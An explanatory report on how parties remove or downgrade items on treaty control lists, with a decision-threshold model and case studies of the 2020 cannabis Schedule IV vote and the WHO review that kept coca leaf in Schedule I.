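# Removing and Downgrading Items on Treaty Control Lists

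## Control schedules and the ways an item can leave or move down one

A control schedule is a treaty's list of controlled items, which the parties can amend by a simpler procedure than the treaty itself. Depending on the treaty, it may also be called an annex, an appendix or a control list. The items may be drugs, animals, plants, chemicals or machine tools, and many schedules sort them into tiers with rules of different strictness. The UN drug conventions, the wildlife trade convention CITES and the Chemical Weapons Convention all work this way. Parties add items more readily than they remove them, and the rules for removal differ considerably between treaties. No AI treaty with such a list exists yet, but anyone designing one would have to decide how parties could remove a capability from the list.

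### Why treaties keep a separate list

The main text of a treaty is hard to change, mostly because states have to ratify or accept each amendment at home. The *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (CITES), as published by InforMEA, requires a two-thirds vote to amend its main text, then acceptances from two-thirds of all parties, and the amendment binds only the states that accept it. Amending its main lists of species requires only the two-thirds vote. The change takes effect 90 days after the meeting for every party that has not entered a reservation, a formal notice that it will not apply the change.

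The gap is even wider in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under Article XV, a single negative vote defeats an amendment to the main text, and an adopted amendment takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it. A change to the Annex on Chemicals can pass without a vote if the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, recommends it and no party objects within 90 days.

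A simpler procedure for changing a list can still make agreement harder. The Rotterdam Convention, which gives importing countries a say over trade in certain hazardous chemicals and pesticides, is an example (Secretariat of the Rotterdam Convention, 2020). The parties can amend its main text by a three-fourths vote if attempts at consensus fail, although three-fourths of them must then ratify the amendment. A change to Annex III, the list of chemicals, is quicker because it needs no ratification and binds every party from a date the conference sets. However, it requires consensus, with no option to vote.

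*The Forms of International Institutional Law* (Gimenez Corte, 2010) traces drug schedules to a compromise in the negotiations for a 1931 convention on the manufacture of narcotics. Delegates, meeting during the economic crisis and concerned about trade, first tried to divide production among the main producing countries by quota. They could not agree on how to run the quotas, and they also disagreed about which drugs to regulate and how strictly. Tiers let them settle by applying different controls to different drugs. An item's place on a list may therefore reflect a bargain as well as a scientific finding, in which case new science alone may not be enough to move it.

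### What a tier does

In the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, Schedule I holds drugs that are highly addictive and liable to abuse, while Schedule II holds drugs that are less so and that doctors use more widely. According to *Scheduling Procedures Under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020), a guide from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, traders need an import and export authorisation for every international shipment of a Schedule I or II drug, but not for the medical preparations in Schedule III. Despite its number, Schedule IV is the strictest tier. It is a subset of Schedule I for drugs that the parties consider particularly harmful, and governments are encouraged to add special measures of their own. A drug that leaves Schedule IV, as cannabis did after a vote in 2020, stays under the full controls of Schedule I.

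The tiers of CITES require different permits. Trade in an Appendix I species requires an export permit and an import permit, and the importing state must be satisfied that the specimen is not for primarily commercial purposes. Trade in an Appendix II species requires only the export permit, and the exporting state's scientists must still advise that the trade will not harm the species' survival. Moving a species from Appendix I to Appendix II therefore allows commercial trade under continued supervision. Appendix III covers species that one country already protects at home and lists to ask the other countries for help.

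Dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses, come under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control regime of 42 states that is not based on a treaty. Its founding document sets up a basic list, an annex of sensitive items and a smaller group of very sensitive ones. An item's tier partly determines how much information governments share with each other. The US Commerce Department explained in *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies* that American companies could export certain sensitive items without an individual licence, but that the United States had promised to share as much information as possible about shipments of such items to non-members.

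### Delisting, downgrade and changes that resemble them

Delisting takes an item off a control schedule, so the treaty no longer controls it. A downgrade keeps the item listed but moves it to a tier with weaker controls. Both happened at the CITES conference in Samarkand in late 2025. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties* (2025), the parties deleted the bontebok, a South African antelope, from Appendix II, and moved the Guadalupe fur seal and a tree called Parlatore's podocarp from Appendix I to Appendix II.

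A chemical can remain on a control list after one of its entries is deleted. According to a summary of the Rotterdam Convention, the parties deleted the entries for certain severely hazardous formulations of two pesticides, monocrotophos and parathion, with effect from January 2006. Both chemicals are still listed in Annex III as pesticides in general. A count of removals based on the amendment history would therefore include two deletions that took neither chemical off the list.

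An exemption leaves an item in its tier but relaxes the controls on some use, part, quantity or population of it. CITES usually writes exemptions as annotations to the species' entry. Annotations to some rosewood listings, for instance, exempt finished products containing up to 10 kg of the listed wood per shipment. The Samarkand meeting also reopened trade in saiga antelope, under strict limits and only for Kazakhstan's population. Even narrow exemptions can be contentious. In 2025 the parties to the Stockholm Convention, which covers persistent pollutants, reopened the listing of the plastics additive UV-328 to allow its use in sealant tape and adhesives for aircraft. IISD's *BRS COPs Protect Health and Environment by Making Visible the Invisible* describes this as a first, and many delegates insisted it must not become a precedent.

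Changing a numerical threshold can also release items from control, though less visibly. Annex III of the Rotterdam Convention covers dusts containing at least 1.5% of the pesticide methyl-parathion. If the parties raised that figure to 5%, the entry would no longer cover a 3% dust, even though methyl-parathion would still be listed. Thresholds matter most for technology, where a fixed figure covers more ordinary products as performance improves. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, records that the Wassenaar states loosened their controls on digital computers in 2013. Computers as a category stayed on the list.

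Under default expiry, a listing lapses on a set date unless it is renewed. The treaties discussed here normally use default persistence, which keeps a listing in force until the parties vote to change it. The drug conventions do contain one control designed to be temporary. While a decision on a new substance is pending, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, the 53-state body that votes on the drug schedules, can have the parties to the 1961 Convention apply Schedule I measures provisionally.

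Finally, a whole regime can end. COCOM, through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries, closed on 31 March 1994, but its lists largely remained in use. Members agreed to keep restricting technology transfers until they had a successor regime. The Nuclear Suppliers Group took over the atomic energy list, and Wassenaar took over the munitions list in a slightly different format. A single state can also exempt itself by withdrawing from a treaty or, under CITES, by entering a reservation on one species, but the item stays listed for everyone else.

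### Grounds for removal

A ground for removal is a reason someone gives for delisting or downgrading an item. The seven main grounds require different evidence.

The parties may discover that an item was listed by mistake and never met the criteria. Article 9 of the Rotterdam Convention is designed for this case. A party that wants a chemical removed from Annex III must submit information that was not available at the time of the listing and that indicates the listing may no longer be justified. New toxicology data would meet this requirement. The party cannot simply repeat an argument it lost the first time, so the review committee does not have to keep reconsidering the same case. However, if the committee misread good evidence, it has no obvious way to correct its mistake on the basis of that same evidence.

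A listing that was right when it was made can also become outdated as the facts change. Drugs in Schedule IV of the 1961 Convention are ones that doctors rarely use, so a new and accepted medical use weakens the case for keeping a drug there even if its dangers are unchanged.

Success is a more awkward reason to relax a control, because the parties observe it while the control is still in force. The bontebok came off its appendix because its population had recovered, and the Bulletin credits conservation by the countries where the species with relaxed controls live. But if the control caused the recovery, removing it may undo the recovery. The counterfactual test depends on what would happen if the parties lifted the control, and CITES attaches safeguards to its downgrades partly for this reason.

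Sometimes the item no longer exists, because a species has died out or every manufacturer has stopped making a chemical. The Rotterdam criteria for listing direct the review committee to consider whether there is evidence of continuing international trade, so the case for listing a chemical is weaker once nobody ships it. Removal carries little risk if the item is gone, but more if production could restart or old stocks remain.

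Ubiquity means that so many actors already have an item that controlling it no longer keeps it from the people the control was supposed to stop, though the item may be as harmful as ever. Drug control uses a similar idea. The 1988 UN convention covers precursors, the chemicals that traffickers use to make drugs, and when the International Narcotics Control Board assesses one, it considers how easily traffickers could switch to a substitute. Controlling the original chemical achieves less where switching is easy. Mature defences, by contrast, are protective measures that are deployed widely enough, and work well enough, to make the item's harm tolerable without the control, even if the control still works. Defences against a disease agent might count as mature if nearly everyone had an effective vaccine.

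The last ground is that the control does more harm than good. The drug conventions have always had two aims that can conflict, preventing abuse and keeping medicines available. Gimenez Corte notes that most of the world's population lacks access to basic controlled medicines such as morphine. The treaties differ in how far the Commission can consider this argument. Under the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances it may weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors, but under the 1961 Convention it can only accept or reject what the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends.

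One observation can fit several grounds. If recorded trade in a listed item falls to zero, the control may have succeeded, the item may have disappeared, or the trade may be continuing illegally. Only the first two are reasons to consider removal.

### Who starts a change, who advises and who decides

The table shows how the rules apply to a removal or downgrade. Under both the 1961 *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* and the 1971 Convention (United Nations, 1976), any party or WHO may start a change.

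| Instrument | Who may start a change | Who advises | What majority decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 drug convention | Any party, or WHO | WHO; the Commission can only accept or reject its recommendation | Simple majority of Commission members present and voting |
| 1971 drug convention | Any party, or WHO | WHO, whose medical and scientific findings are binding | Two-thirds of all Commission members (36 of 53) |
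| CITES, Appendices I and II | Any party | The Secretariat, after consulting the other parties | Two-thirds of parties present and voting |
| Chemical Weapons Convention schedules | Any party | The Director-General evaluates, the Executive Council recommends | No objection within 90 days; otherwise the Conference, by consensus or, failing that, two-thirds of those present and voting |
| Rotterdam Convention, Annex III | Any party with new information | Chemical Review Committee | Consensus |
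| Wassenaar Arrangement (not a treaty) | Any participating state | Experts Group | Consensus |

CITES Appendix III is not in the table because removing a species from it requires no vote. The country that listed the species can withdraw it at any time, and the withdrawal takes effect 30 days after the Secretariat tells the other parties.

None of these systems requires a larger majority to remove an item than to list it, but the 1961 and 1971 Conventions treat abstentions differently. Suppose 20 members of the Commission vote to remove a substance, 19 vote against and 14 abstain. Under the 1961 Convention the substance is removed, because abstentions do not count. Under the 1971 Convention the proposal falls 16 votes short, because abstentions have the same effect as votes against. However, the 1961 Convention allows the Commission to remove a substance only if WHO recommends it, whereas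 the 1971 Convention allows removal against WHO's recommendation, provided the Commission does not substitute medical or scientific views of its own.

Any party can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review a decision by the Commission. The party has 90 days to do so under the 1961 Convention and 180 days under the 1971 Convention. The Council can confirm, alter or reverse the decision.

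When parties decide by consensus, any one of them can block a change to the list. In 2025 the Rotterdam parties agreed to list two substances but could not agree on several others, including mercury, methyl bromide and chlorpyrifos, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). The same rule would let one party block the removal of any chemical already listed. Consensus decisions under Wassenaar constrain states less, because participating states license exports under their own laws and have some discretion over how they apply what they have agreed.

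The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that even a flexible procedure can be slow. Its Annex on Chemicals did not change until November 2019, when the Conference approved two proposals to amend Schedule 1, one from Canada, the Netherlands and the United States and the other from Russia. CBW Events reports that, after a difficult year, the formal proceedings took a few seconds and both proposals passed by consensus. The OPCW, which implements the treaty, notified the parties on 10 December 2019, and the changes took effect 180 days later (OPCW 2020).

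### The two errors, and how sure one has to be

Parties deciding whether to remove an item can err by lifting a control that is still needed or by keeping one that is not. The first error tends to be conspicuous, because harm follows and people remember the vote. The second tends to be harder to notice, because its effects are medicines that patients do not get, or sales and research that do not happen.

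How sure should the parties be before they lift a control? Let *q* be the chance that the hazard remains, so that lifting would be a mistake. Let *L* be the loss from lifting wrongly, and *K* the cost of keeping the control wrongly, each measured against what the right decision would have brought. Lifting then carries an expected loss of *qL*, and keeping carries an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*K*. Lifting is the better choice when

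*qL* < (1 − *q*)*K*

Adding *qK* to both sides gives *q*(*K* + *L*) < *K*, and so

*q* < *K* / (*K* + *L*)

If wrongly lifting the control would be 49 times as bad as wrongly keeping it, then *K* = 1 and *L* = 49, and the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. The parties should lift the control only if they are more than 98% sure that the hazard has gone. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, which helps because states may agree roughly on a ratio when they cannot agree on either figure.

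The formula is a simplification that treats a hazard as either present or absent, but it is still useful for seeing what would move the threshold. The burden of an unnecessary control usually builds up year by year, so *K* depends on when the parties will next review the item. If *K* is 1 for each year and the next review is ten years away, the total *K* is 10, and the threshold rises from 2% to 10/59, about 17%. The threshold also rises if the parties could restore the control quickly after a mistake. If this cut *L* from 49 to 9, the threshold with *K* = 1 would be 10%.

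A downgrade also changes the calculation, because it adds an option between full control and removal. Suppose that moving an item down one tier removes 80% of the burden of an unnecessary control and exposes the world to only 20% of the loss if the hazard remains. With *K* = 1 and *L* = 49, the downgrade has a lower expected loss than full control when *q* is below about 7.5%, and a lower expected loss than removal when *q* is above about 0.5%. At *q* = 2%, full control and removal each have an expected loss of 0.98, compared with 0.39 for the downgrade. These percentages are invented, and a real tier might offer a much worse trade-off. But if a weaker tier keeps most of the protection at a fraction of the burden, it can be worth using well before anyone is sure enough to delist.

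States will also put different values on *L*, and the voting rule determines whose value counts. Suppose three states set *K* at 1 but set *L* at 9, 24 and 49. Their thresholds are 10%, 4% and 2%. If they agree that *q* is 3%, two of the three will vote to lift the control, which is enough under a two-thirds rule. Under consensus, the control stays until the most cautious state, with the 2% threshold, also agrees.

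## Cannabis and Schedule IV: the 2020 vote

On 2 December 2020 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis and cannabis resin from Schedule IV of the 1961 Convention. Both stayed in Schedule I, so they were downgraded rather than delisted. The vote came exactly four years after WHO announced a review of cannabis. The review produced six recommendations, and this was the only one that passed.

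### How Schedule IV adds to Schedule I

The *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* applies its full set of general controls to drugs in Schedule I. Governments estimate how much of each drug their country will need, report what they make and trade, and limit its use to medicine and science. Schedule II drugs are subject to the same controls, except for some rules on retail sale. Schedule III covers only preparations (mixtures that contain a controlled drug) and requires less paperwork.

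A Schedule IV drug is also in Schedule I, and the Schedule IV listing gives governments two extra duties. They must adopt any special measures they consider necessary because of the drug's particularly dangerous properties. They must also ban it outside research if they judge that a ban would best protect public health in their country.

A 1958 draft of the treaty, included in the conference records (United Nations, 1964), was much stricter. It would have obliged every party to prohibit Schedule IV drugs, except in small amounts for research, and it had an article headed "Prohibition of Cannabis". Canada and the United Kingdom objected that states should not commit themselves in advance to banning whatever the Commission might later add, and the final text left the judgement to each government. John Collins, who wrote the historical part of Tennant's *Cannabis re-classification confirmed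 in knife-edge vote* (2020), explains that the remaining duty was weak because no other state could legitimately challenge a government that broke the treaty by refusing to adopt special measures it believed necessary.

To place a drug in Schedule IV, WHO must find that it is "particularly liable to abuse and to produce ill effects" and that it has no substantial therapeutic advantages that offset this danger. An advantage counts only if drugs outside Schedule IV lack it. A dangerous painkiller that worked no better than an ordinary one would therefore still qualify, however useful it was. The Convention has no separate test for removing a drug, so WHO asked whether cannabis still met these conditions.

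### The original listing

Cannabis had been under international control since 1925, but the 1961 Convention was the first treaty to put it in a category for drugs with little medical value. *History, science, and politics of international cannabis scheduling, 2015–2021* (Riboulet-Zemouli, Krawitz and Ghehiouèche, 2021) traces the medical case for this to a 1954 WHO recommendation that called for efforts to abolish cannabis from legitimate medical practice. WHO repeated the advice throughout the 1950s. According to the research they cite, it rested largely on personal views and anecdotes, and its sources included reports from the South African police. All three writers took part in the later review as advocates of reform. Transform (2020), a campaign group, goes further and blames racist and colonial attitudes. But WHO (2019) itself confirmed that its expert committee had never formally reviewed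 cannabis since the original listing.

The United States judged the drafters more kindly. In *CND* (2020), the official explanation of its votes, the U.S. government said that the 1961 listing reflected serious harm to public health and the lack of any accepted medical use, and that the drafters understood that cannabis could leave Schedule IV if well-controlled trials later found such a use. On this view, the listing was a reasonable provisional judgement. Still, the drafters knew very little about cannabis. Scientists had not yet identified delta-9-tetrahydrocannabinol (THC) as its main psychoactive substance.

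### The WHO review

The Expert Committee on Drug Dependence is a group of independent scientists who advise WHO on the drug schedules. It assesses a substance's therapeutic usefulness, its liability to cause abuse and dependence, and its harm to public health and society. In a pre-review, the committee decides whether there is enough evidence to justify a full assessment. In a critical review, it carries out that assessment and recommends a schedule. WHO's Director-General then sends the recommendation to the UN Secretary-General, who passes it to the Commission.

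The Commission asked WHO for an updated report on cannabis in 2009, and the International Narcotics Control Board, the committee and the Czech Republic also made requests between 2014 and 2016. WHO started collecting data in December 2016. The committee carried out the pre-review in June 2018, at a meeting devoted entirely to cannabis and its components, and the critical review that November. It sent governments a questionnaire and held open sessions for patients, doctors, researchers and companies. A hundred civil society organisations complained of bias and inconsistencies in the pre-review papers, and Riboulet-Zemouli and colleagues report that the papers for the critical review corrected almost all of these. Other reformers remained dissatisfied, including Walsh, who welcomed the advice on Schedule IV in *WHO's First-Ever Critical Review of Cannabis* but called some of the review's methods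 and outcomes dubious.

The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Consideration of the notification from the World Health Organization concerning scheduling* (2020) reproduces the committee's reasoning. The committee found that daily users of cannabis can become physically dependent and that long-term use increases the risk of anxiety, depression and psychotic illness. But it found that cannabis does not carry a significant risk of death, unlike the drugs that shared Schedule IV with it, such as heroin and the fentanyl analogues. It also found that some oral cannabis medicines help with certain forms of pain and epilepsy, though it acknowledged that robust evidence on medical use was limited. It concluded that cannabis did not meet the criteria for Schedule IV.

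The committee then considered whether cannabis belonged in Schedule I or Schedule II. Although it thought cannabis less risky than most Schedule I drugs, it recommended keeping cannabis in Schedule I because use and the resulting health problems are so widespread. Deleting the entry from the schedule would probably have changed nothing unless the parties also amended the treaty, because, as Riboulet-Zemouli and colleagues point out, Article 2 of the Convention itself ties cannabis to the Schedule I controls.

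### Six recommendations and two postponements

In January 2019, WHO sent its recommendations on cannabis, THC (known medically as dronabinol) and cannabidiol, a non-psychoactive component of the plant.

| Recommendation | Majority needed | Result on 2 December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1: delete cannabis and resin from Schedule IV of the 1961 Convention | Simple | Adopted, 27 to 25, 1 abstention |
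| 5.2: move dronabinol from Schedule II of the 1971 Convention to Schedule I of the 1961 Convention | Simple to add, two-thirds to delete | Addition rejected, 23 to 28, 2 abstentions; no vote on deletion |
| 5.3: move six chemical relatives of dronabinol from Schedule I of the 1971 Convention to Schedule I of the 1961 Convention | Simple to add, two-thirds to delete | No vote |
| 5.4: delete the entry "extracts and tinctures of cannabis" from Schedule I of the 1961 Convention | Simple | Rejected, 24 to 27, 2 abstentions |
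| 5.5: add a footnote exempting preparations that are mainly cannabidiol, with at most 0.2% THC | Simple | Rejected, 6 to 43, 4 abstentions |
| 5.6: add certain medicines containing THC to Schedule III of the 1961 Convention | Simple | Treated as rejected once 5.2 had failed |

UNODC (2020) counts eight recommendations because it treats each addition and deletion in 5.2 and 5.3 separately.

The Commission was due to vote in March 2019, but WHO had missed the deadline for submitting recommendations. States wanted more time, so they postponed the vote by consensus and held two question-and-answer meetings with WHO. In March 2020 they postponed it again, until December. IDPC, a network of drug policy organisations, describes this second delay as hard fought and Russia as especially active in challenging the committee's advice (IDPC 2020). More than 600 participants from over 100 countries then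 attended three rounds of online meetings on the details.

Much of the delay concerned the voting rules. Because the two treaties require different majorities, the Commission could add dronabinol to one but fail to delete it from the other, leaving it controlled under both. Two days before the vote, states agreed that if the deletion failed, the Commission would treat the addition as rejected too. In practice, moving dronabinol would therefore have required a two-thirds majority. The Commission never had to apply this rule, because the addition did not win even a simple majority.

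WHO had designed the recommendations as a package, but the Commission voted on them separately. Riboulet-Zemouli and colleagues argue that the separate votes hid the recommendations' purpose. Putting dronabinol in Schedule I of the 1961 Convention would have tightened the controls on medicines that contain it, but Recommendation 5.6 would have let governments relax them. Recommendation 5.6 would also have treated synthetic and plant-based THC medicines equally. After the vote, the plant-based ones remained under stricter control.

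### Reasons for and against

The roll calls in the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Report on the reconvened sixty-third session* (2020) show that support for removing cannabis from Schedule IV (recommendation 5.1) did not extend to the rest of the package. Canada, El Salvador, India, Mexico, the United States and Uruguay voted for 5.1 but against moving dronabinol. Afghanistan, Hungary and Peru did the opposite.

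Most supporters said they were following the science and denied that they were liberalising anything. According to the notes in CND Blog's *CND 63rd Session Reconvened* (2020), the United Kingdom said the change matched the evidence on therapeutic benefits but did not mean support for looser international control. Germany, speaking for the EU's member states, hoped it would allow more medical research. Thailand voted yes while reaffirming its zero-tolerance policy. Jamaica was more enthusiastic and said the review confirmed what it had always known about a traditional medicine.

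Russia spoke for 29 states that opposed the change. They found the evidence too limited to justify rescheduling, feared the public would conclude that cannabis was no longer harmful, and said that existing rules did not restrict medical access. Singapore objected that there was no international consensus. Nigeria pointed out how many people already abused the drug. Chile, quoted in UN News' *UN commission reclassifies cannabis, yet still considered harmful*, cited cannabis's links to depression, cognitive deficits and psychotic symptoms. Kenya maintained that departing from the 1961 arrangement required a two-thirds majority, but the Convention does not require one.

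Many of these objections did not address the Schedule IV test, whose conditions include neither the number of people who abuse a drug nor the impression a vote might give. The worry about public impressions had some basis, though. UN News first ran its report under a headline saying that cannabis was "no longer considered risky", and changed the headline after the vote. Keeping the drug in Schedule I does not remove the danger that people will misread a downgrade.

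The two sides also disagreed about research. The United States suggested that the Schedule IV label might have deterred scientists, but Pakistan replied that countries were already researching cannabis successfully. Jason Eligh, in the same analysis as Tennant, counts 563 clinical trials of cannabis or related compounds in 2019. Research therefore continued under Schedule IV, but the counterfactual test requires an estimate of how many trials would have taken place without it, which this count cannot provide.

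### What changed in law and in practice

The decision took effect in January 2021 and became final that April. Governments no longer had the additional Schedule IV duties for cannabis, but every Schedule I control remained, including the limit to medical and scientific purposes. Countries could keep stricter rules, as Nigeria, Egypt and Iran pointed out, because Article 39 of the Convention allows parties to go beyond its requirements.

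At the meeting, most governments that discussed their domestic law said it would stay the same. Among those that voted against the change, China said it would maintain strict control, Kazakhstan that it would continue its current policies, and Hungary that all drug use would remain illegal. Turkey reserved its position on whether to implement the decision. Among those that voted in favor, Morocco stressed that cannabis was still prohibited under its law, and Ecuador described rules on therapeutic use that it was already drafting. These statements are evidence only of what governments intended at the time.

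Many countries had relaxed their rules while cannabis was still in Schedule IV. By the time of the vote, more than 50 had medical cannabis programmes, and Canada, Uruguay and 15 US states had legalised recreational use. Eligh concluded that the reclassification was inconsequential compared with what individual governments had already done. He also expected no effect on illegal markets, since the drug was still prohibited outside medicine and science.

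### The earlier case of dronabinol

The Commission had already downgraded delta-9-THC, the plant's main psychoactive ingredient, under the 1971 Convention. That treaty also has four schedules, but they run from the strictest, Schedule I, to the weakest, Schedule IV. All forms of THC started in Schedule I. In April 1991, on WHO's advice, the Commission moved delta-9-THC to Schedule II. The WHO committee had been considering a synthetic medicine, and the change had no practical effect on medicines made from the plant, which came under the 1961 Convention.

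WHO later recommended moving the substance down again, to Schedule III, but the Commission did not adopt the recommendation. By 2018 the committee favored stricter control. Illegal producers were now selling extracts such as butane hash oil, some containing as much as 90% THC, and the committee judged these at least as harmful as cannabis. It therefore recommended placing the substance in Schedule I of the 1961 Convention, alongside the plant. It recommended the convention's weaker Schedule III for the approved medicines because it found that they were not associated with abuse and that nobody was diverting them for other uses.

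The Commission rejected WHO's advice to relax the control on dronabinol and, years later, its advice to tighten it, so dronabinol stayed in Schedule II of the 1971 Convention. The case also shows why a schedule entry can be too broad to assess. The evidence supported different controls for prescribed capsules and hash oil, although both contain the same molecule.

### New evidence, old error or politics

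The 2020 cannabis downgrade mainly corrected an old error. Newer medical evidence made the change easier to argue for, but the downgrade passed only because enough governments had changed their politics.

The error was about how dangerous cannabis is. The committee mainly argued that cannabis does not kill people as heroin does. It did not suggest that cannabis had become safer since 1961, and if anything, some illegal products had become stronger. So if cannabis did not meet the danger condition in 2018, it very probably did not meet it in 1961 either, and nobody had checked. "Particularly liable" is a matter of degree, and the treaty sets no threshold for it, but a category that treats cannabis and heroin as equally dangerous is hard to defend on any reading.

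The evidence of medical benefit was new, but it fitted the listing less well. The United States relied mostly on Epidiolex, an epilepsy medicine that its regulator approved in 2018. Epidiolex is purified cannabidiol, and the United States acknowledged that no one had approved the cannabis plant as a safe and effective treatment for any condition. Its argument works only if the benefits of a preparation count in favour of the plant it comes from, which the treaty's wording does not settle.

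Evidence cannot explain why members voted differently, since all 53 had the same documents. In an especially clear example, only six members voted for the footnote in Recommendation 5.5, although the committee had found that cannabidiol had no potential for abuse or dependence. The United States said it did not dispute the science but objected that the footnote would in effect amend the treaty by the wrong procedure. The United Kingdom objected that the footnote conflicted with British law and set the wrong THC limit.

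Tennant writes that the vote on Schedule IV would have seemed unthinkable a few years earlier. He points to the legalisation of recreational cannabis in Canada and a growing number of US states, and to a 2018 ruling by South Africa's Constitutional Court that a ban on private use by adults was unconstitutional. Canada, the United States and South Africa all voted yes. Those political changes would not have removed cannabis from Schedule IV without WHO's recommendation. Even with it, if one supporter had voted no, the vote would have tied 26–26 and cannabis would have stayed there.

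## The coca leaf: an item listed for what can be made from it

The WHO committee that recommended relaxing the controls on cannabis advised in October 2025 that coca leaf stay in Schedule I of the 1961 Convention. Its main reason was that people can easily make cocaine from the leaf, although it found that chewing the leaf or drinking it as tea did not appear to pose a particularly serious risk to public health. Since the committee proposed no change, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs held no vote, and the governments that wanted coca leaf removed had no decision to contest.

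### Two grounds for listing a drug

Under the 1961 Convention, WHO can recommend controlling a substance on either of two grounds. The first, similar harm, applies if people are liable to abuse the substance much as they abuse drugs already in Schedule I or II, with similar ill effects. The second, convertibility, applies if someone could turn the substance into one of those drugs. *International Drug Scheduling* (2026), a notice from the US Food and Drug Administration, reproduces the committee's recommendation on coca, which quotes WHO's guidance on convertibility. Under that guidance, a substance is convertible if making a controlled drug from it is easy enough, and the yield good enough, to be "practicable and profitable" for a clandestine manufacturer.

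Either ground is enough, so a substance can qualify for control without doing any harm itself. Jelsma and Walsh, in *Coca review denouement*, give the example of thebaine, a compound in some opium poppies that chemists can convert into morphine. Some ingredients of the synthetic opioids methadone and pethidine are also in the schedules for this reason. (Martin Jelsma works for the Transnational Institute and John Walsh for the Washington Office on Latin America, and both argued for coca's removal.)

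Schedule I applies the same controls, including the limit to medical and scientific purposes, whatever the reason an item was listed. That limit matters a great deal for coca but little for a methadone ingredient, which hardly anyone wants to consume. Dawson White, a plant researcher quoted in CND Blog's *48th meeting of the WHO Expert Committee on Drug Dependence (ECDD)* (2025), told the committee that more than 11 million people use coca leaf every day.

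WHO's original case against coca leaf was that chewing it was harmful. Its expert committee discussed the practice in 1952 and 1954 and concluded that it was a form of addiction. *The UN Coca Leaf Review and Indigenous Peoples' Rights* (Jelsma and Walsh, 2025) describes an earlier report on the leaf, published by a UN commission of enquiry in 1950, as racially prejudiced. In 1992, WHO's committee gave a different reason for keeping the leaf in Schedule I: cocaine was "readily extractable" from it. According to Jelsma and Walsh, WHO had carried out no new study.

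### What the review found

Bolivia asked for a critical review in 2023, and Colombia supported the request. WHO commissioned four teams of academics to go through the research, and 91 countries answered its questionnaire. The committee heard from governments, researchers and campaigners on 20 October 2025, then met in private until 22 October.

Cultivated coca contains little cocaine, between 0.11% and 1.02% of the weight of the dried leaf. People who chew it report mild stimulation. The committee knew of no fatal overdose after traditional use, although laboratory tests cannot readily distinguish coca leaf from cocaine in such cases. In a recent study of more than 1,300 people who reported ever chewing coca, 2.3% met a standard criterion for dependence. The known side effects appeared limited but included mouth problems and effects on the heart and circulation. However, chewing or swallowing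 the leaf can produce blood levels of cocaine that overlap with those from inhaling or injecting the drug.

The evidence of medical benefit was weak. Small studies suggested that coca might lower blood sugar after meals, and results on altitude sickness were mixed. Deus Mubangizi, the WHO director who presented the review, said many of the submissions were commentaries and some studies were too small or too poorly designed to count as robust evidence. His remarks come from the notes in CND Blog's *Interactive dialogue on the WHO ECDD recommendations* (2025).

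The academics' draft report was more favourable to coca than the committee's recommendation. It found no "clinically meaningful public health harms" from the leaf but, as Filter's *WHO Review* reports, substantial harms from the strategies governments use to control it. The committee said only that traditional use did not appear to pose a particularly serious risk and that its long-term safety was not well documented.

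### Why the committee kept coca leaf in Schedule I

The committee relied on the fact that coca leaf can be converted into cocaine. It found that the process is straightforward and requires no special expertise or equipment. A tonne of fresh leaves yields about 1.4 kg of cocaine base. A hectare of coca produces about 4.2 tonnes of leaves a year, enough to make a little over 5 kg of cocaine hydrochloride after the final stage of processing. In at least some countries, most of the coca crop already goes to illegal cocaine production.

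The committee also noted that coca cultivation was rising and that world cocaine production had grown by 34% in 2023. The UN drugs office put that year's total at a record 3,708 tonnes, according to CND Blog's *Reconvened 68th Session CND* (2025). In these circumstances, the committee thought that reducing or removing the controls on coca leaf could pose "an especially serious risk to public health".

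Several governments agreed. Peru, a major grower, said removal would have diverted more coca to traffickers. Argentina feared a precedent that could lead to the removal of other, plainly harmful substances. Bolivia replied that the committee was judging the plant by what clandestine laboratories do with it.

### Advice that leaves nothing to vote on

The Commission considered the committee's advice on 10 March 2026. It added two synthetic opioids and a synthetic cannabinoid to the schedules with no votes against. For coca leaf, the chair announced that there was "no scheduling action foreseen", according to the United Nations transcript. Some people had expected a vote, and the FDA was still referring to the outcome of one in February.

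WHO (2026) explains that no vote was required because it had proposed no change. It also writes that the Commission "confirmed" the need to keep coca leaf in Schedule I, but the Commission never put that question to its members. There is no record for coca like the one for cannabis, where the roll call shows which governments wanted the change and many of them explained why.

A vote would not have helped Bolivia and Colombia, because the Commission can only accept or reject WHO's advice, and WHO had not recommended moving coca leaf out of Schedule I. Supporters of removal therefore had to persuade WHO's expert committee before they could seek a majority among governments.

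The International Drug Policy Consortium's *WHO upholds coca leaf ban, defying evidence and ignoring Indigenous rights* (2025) suggested appealing WHO's recommendation to the UN's Economic and Social Council, which might trigger a vote. But the Council reviews the Commission's decisions, and the Commission had made none here. The appeal would have had to establish that the Council can review WHO's advice directly, which seems doubtful.

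The need for a WHO recommendation can also hinder governments that want more control. At the March session, Kenya urged WHO to evaluate tramadol, an opioid painkiller, and to keep considering ketamine, neither of which is under international control. The requirement therefore favours keeping the schedules as they are, and it acts as a ratchet towards more control only because far more drugs have been added than removed. Jelsma and Walsh write that a recommendation to remove coca leaf from the schedules altogether would have been the first of its kind since the Convention came into force.

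### "It does little harm, so it should come off"

The simplest argument for removing coca leaf runs as follows:

1. Chewing coca leaf or drinking it as tea does little harm.
2. A substance belongs in Schedule I only if it does harm similar to that of the drugs already listed.
3. Therefore coca leaf does not belong in Schedule I, and the parties should remove it.

The claim about harm is probably true. So many people chew coca that doctors would very likely have noticed by now if it often killed people or made them severely dependent. The long-term effects are less certain, and a shortage of good studies does not prove that the leaf is safe. Peru wanted the controls to stay until science had shown the leaf to be harmless.

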